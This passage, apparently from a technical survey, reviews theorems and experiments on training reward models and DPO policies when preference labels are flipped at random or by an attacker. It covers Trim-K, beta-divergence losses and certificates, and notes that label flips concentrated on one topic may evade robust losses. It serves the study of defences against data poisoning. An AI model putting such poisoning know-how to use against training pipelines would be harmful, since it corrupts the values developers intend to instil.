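The correction does not work against targeted flips. If an attacker has reversed every label on 1% of the prompts, a true 90% preference on those prompts appears as 10%. Correcting for a 1% flip rate lowers this to 9%, which slightly strengthens the false preference.

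### Why ordinary losses survive random flips

Random flips may need no special method. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove a bound for ordinary preference losses, including DPO's. In their setup, prompts fall into two groups, each with a different fixed token as the better answer. The prompts' features lie on a sphere and cluster around a central direction for each group. Training is short enough that the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value.

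The bound depends on a concentration γ, which is larger for tighter groups. With N comparisons and d features, the share of new comparisons that the model ranks wrongly is at most of order exp(−dγ²/(5(2+γ))), provided that the flip rate is below one half by at least a constant times

((2+γ)/γ) × √(log N / N).

For γ = 1, N = 10,000 and d = 4,096, the theorem holds for flip rates up to about 41%, ignoring constants, and the error is practically zero. For γ = 0.05, it requires roughly 76,000 comparisons even when no labels are flipped. The theorem gives one reason why accuracy can fall so little under random flips, which is that the majority of the labels still identifies the right boundary if the two groups are well separated.

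Im and Li tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter language model, using statements that express particular character traits. They found that the damage from noise depended on how the data were distributed. The model's features had almost equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to their group's centre, so each group is compact, but the theorem also needs the two groups to point in sufficiently different directions. Typical reward-model data fit the setup less well, because the two answers change with every prompt. The theorem also covers only ranking, so random flips can still shrink the margins.

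### A limited budget of adversarial flips

Yang and colleagues published a defence in October 2026 against an attacker who can flip any labels they choose, up to K in total. It relies on the fact that, in DPO with log-linear policies, flipping the label on comparison i changes that comparison's gradient by βvᵢ, where vᵢ is the difference between the two answers' features and β is DPO's penalty coefficient. This change is the same at every stage of training, and its length doesn't depend on which answer the label favours. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do.

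Trim-K removes the K comparisons that could do the most damage, whether or not their labels look suspicious. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. An optional penalty holds the policy's weights near their starting values.

The theorem bounds how far the average gradient on attacked, trimmed data can be from the gradient that ordinary DPO would have on clean data. Its explicit form has three parts, for N comparisons:

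1. the sum of the K largest possible damages, divided by N;
2. K times the largest remaining damage, divided by N;
3. K times the largest remaining damage, divided by N − K.

The first part alone is the corresponding bound for DPO with no defence, so the explicit guarantee is never better than that bound. A sharper version replaces the first two parts with the actual bias from trimming, which may be small, but calculating it requires the clean labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't rank the methods.

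Their main test did use a model of the kind the theorem covers, a linear policy on 384 frozen features from a small sentence-embedding model. They flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured the KL divergence from the policy that clean data would have produced. When the attacker flipped the comparisons that would do the most damage, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. But this attack flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes, so the remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data.

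Trimming helped much less against an attack that aimed at a particular policy. With the optional penalty in both cases, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. At smaller budgets, the lost information and the bias from the penalty sometimes did more harm than the attack would have. Underestimating K invalidates the guarantee, and overestimating it removes more honest data.

The theorem's bound on the policy is extremely loose at this scale. If every feature difference has length 1, β = 1, and training uses all 384 dimensions, the bound without the optional penalty is more than a million nats, while the measured divergences are below 0.2.

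### A breakdown theorem for regression networks

Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, proved a result about neural networks themselves. Their networks predict numerical labels. For bell-shaped errors, and for a given estimate s of the size of a typical error, training maximises the average of

exp(−βr²/(2s²)),

where r is the gap between a label and the prediction. (This β sets the strength of the protection and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) At β = 0.5, a label one typical error away has a weight of 0.78, one three errors away has 0.11 and one five errors away has 0.002. As β approaches zero, the method becomes least squares, which gives every label the same weight. Training alternates between updating the network and updating s.

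The breakdown point is usually defined in terms of an estimate's parameters, but a network's weights are a poor measure of whether it has failed. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by a million and dividing the weights out of it by a million leaves every prediction unchanged, as does swapping two hidden units. Ghosh and Jana therefore say that training breaks down if a prediction at some training input, or the estimated error size s, goes to infinity.

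By this definition, least squares, like the mean, has a breakdown point of zero, because its predictions follow the average label, which any share of bad labels can move without limit. When β is above zero, very distant labels have almost no weight, and Ghosh and Jana's theorem gives a breakdown point of one half for 0 < β ≤ 1.

The theorem covers contaminating distributions that move off to infinity, so that eventually almost none of the bad labels lie within any fixed range. One example is a normal distribution whose mean grows without limit. The theorem assumes that the share of bad labels is the same at every input, that the inputs are clean, and that the network can represent the true function. It doesn't cover bad labels that stay at a moderate distance, or an adversary who concentrates bad labels on a few inputs.

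The stated conditions also seem too weak. Suppose that β = 0.5 and that 40% of the labels are far away and twenty times more tightly clustered than the clean ones. A network that predicts the distant cluster, with a correspondingly small s, then has a lower loss than any network that follows the clean majority. As the cluster moves to infinity, so do the network's predictions, even though less than half of the data is bad. A breakdown point of one half therefore also requires that the bad labels aren't much more tightly clustered than the clean ones.

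The theorem also assumes that each input has unlimited labels, most of them clean. In a real dataset with one label per input, a flexible enough network can match every label exactly. The gaps between its predictions and the labels are then all zero, so every label, including the bad ones, keeps its full weight.

The method often works well in practice. In one simulation, a network with 10,351 weights learned a wavy curve from 800 points, with bad labels about twenty standard deviations from the truth. The table shows the mean squared error on clean test data, where the lowest possible error is 0.010 because of noise.

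| Training method | No bad labels | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.201 | 0.410 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.116 | 0.315 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| β = 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The network had more weights than data points, yet training with β = 0.3 or more ignored nearly all the bad labels. The theorem gives β = 0.1 and β = 0.3 the same breakdown point, but at 30% corruption their errors differ by a factor of more than twenty. On three real datasets, the best β gave 16–22% less error than least squares. However, the error measure excluded the largest fifth of the test errors, which favours robust methods, and the researchers used the same measure to choose β.

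### What this means for binary labels

Preference labels are bounded, and if a network predicts the probability that the first answer wins, its prediction stays between 0 and 1 whatever the labels are. So even least squares never breaks down in Ghosh and Jana's sense, and we learn nothing useful about preferences from their theorem.

*rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) presents the same researchers' classification method, which includes a β-divergence loss for labels with a fixed set of values. With two possible labels and β = 1, this loss is the squared difference between label and predicted probability that Chi and Scott used to limit the influence of contradictory labels in logistic regression.

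But the β-divergence loss doesn't undo random flips. If flips have reduced a 90% preference to a recorded 66%, a network that can fit any probability will minimise the loss at 66%, as it would with the ordinary loss. The β-divergence loss can help only if the network is too limited to fit every comparison's probability, in which case a contradictory label affects the fit less than it would with the ordinary loss.

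Jana and Ghosh prove a bound on the extra loss on clean data that results from training on labels flipped at random at a rate η below one half. For two classes and β = 1, the bound is η/(1−2η), which is 0.125 at 10% flips and 0.75 at 30%. Predicting 50% for every pair has an extra loss of at most 0.5, so above 25% flips the bound is weaker than the one for that constant prediction. They tested the method on image classification, where it improved resistance to wrong labels, but did not test it on preferences.

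### Certificates

A certificate is an upper limit on the damage that any attack within a given budget could do to a particular training procedure on a particular dataset. It can be much tighter than the bound from a worst-case theorem, which must hold for every dataset that meets the theorem's assumptions. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates certificates for a model that keeps learning from new data. At each step, with probability ε, the adversary sees the current weights and chooses the next data point.

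The method assigns a number, called a potential, to every possible setting of the weights. If the current loss plus the expected change in potential never exceeds c, whatever the adversary does, then the average loss over a long run can't exceed c either, because the changes in potential cancel out. Any choice of potential gives a valid limit on the average loss. For a linear classifier, convex optimisation can find a good quadratic potential.

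In the reward-learning test, a frozen BERT model (an early language model) turned each prompt and answer into features, and a linear head learned to predict people's HelpSteer ratings of single answers, rather than comparisons between answers. Training used a hinge loss, which is zero once a prediction agrees with the label by a sufficient margin. The theorem covers this kind of linear head when the labels are binary, but HelpSteer's ratings are graded. Both the certificates and the simulated attacks showed that poorly chosen training settings left the model vulnerable. In similar tests on images, with 1–5% corruption, every simulated attack did less damage than the certificate's upper bound, so the damage from the worst possible attack must lie between the two.

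A head with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1, so a certificate above 1 gives no assurance that the model has learned anything. Because the loss is an average over a chosen target distribution, a developer worried about an attack on one topic would have to calculate a separate certificate for that topic.

Because a flip has a fixed effect, preference labels allow a simpler certificate. Zhou and colleagues' argument about gradients applies to a linear head trained with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of its weights, provided feature differences have length at most 1. The penalty adds a curvature of λ in every direction, so flipping a share ε of the labels moves the fitted weights by at most ε/λ, however many features there are. At ε = 1% and λ = 0.1, no margin changes by more than 0.1 points.

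This guarantee doesn't depend on the dimension, but it can be less useful in high dimensions. If 4,096 features all vary equally, the curvature from the data is at most 0.00006 in each direction, and a penalty of 0.1 shrinks the fitted reward to about 0.06% of its proper size. A three-point margin becomes 0.002 points, which a change of 0.1 could easily reverse. If a few directions account for most of the variation and the reward depends on those, the penalty shrinks the reward much less and the guarantee can be informative.

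### Proofs and measurements

| Work | What the theorem covers | What the researchers tested | Does the theorem cover the tested model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Ordinary maximum likelihood for a table of rewards | Small reward networks and 7-billion-parameter DPO | No |
| Im and Li | Ordinary losses early in training, with two compact groups of prompts | An 8-billion-parameter model on simple statements | Approximately |
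| Yang and colleagues | Linear policies on fixed features, up to K flips | A linear policy on frozen features | Nearly, but the bound is vacuous |
| Ghosh and Jana | Regression networks with infinitely distant bad labels | Small regression networks with finite bad labels | The network, but not the corruption |
| Bose and colleagues | Linear classifiers on fixed features | A linear head on frozen BERT features | Nearly, apart from the graded ratings |

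(The "nearly" for Yang and colleagues reflects that they prove the result for gradient descent on the full dataset but trained on random batches.)

The experiments match the theorems most closely when the features are frozen. The largest gains came in tests with heavy artificial corruption, such as extreme numerical labels or flipped labels that the defence was designed to remove. On unmodified human preferences, the best evidence is R³M's gain of about four points in win rate, which its theorem doesn't explain.

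None of these tests trained a full reward network on a small number of flipped labels concentrated in one topic, the attack that did so much damage in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Robust losses may not help much against this attack, because they reduce the influence of labels that contradict the model. If an attacker has flipped most labels on a topic and the network learns that topic separately, the honest labels will contradict the model and lose influence.
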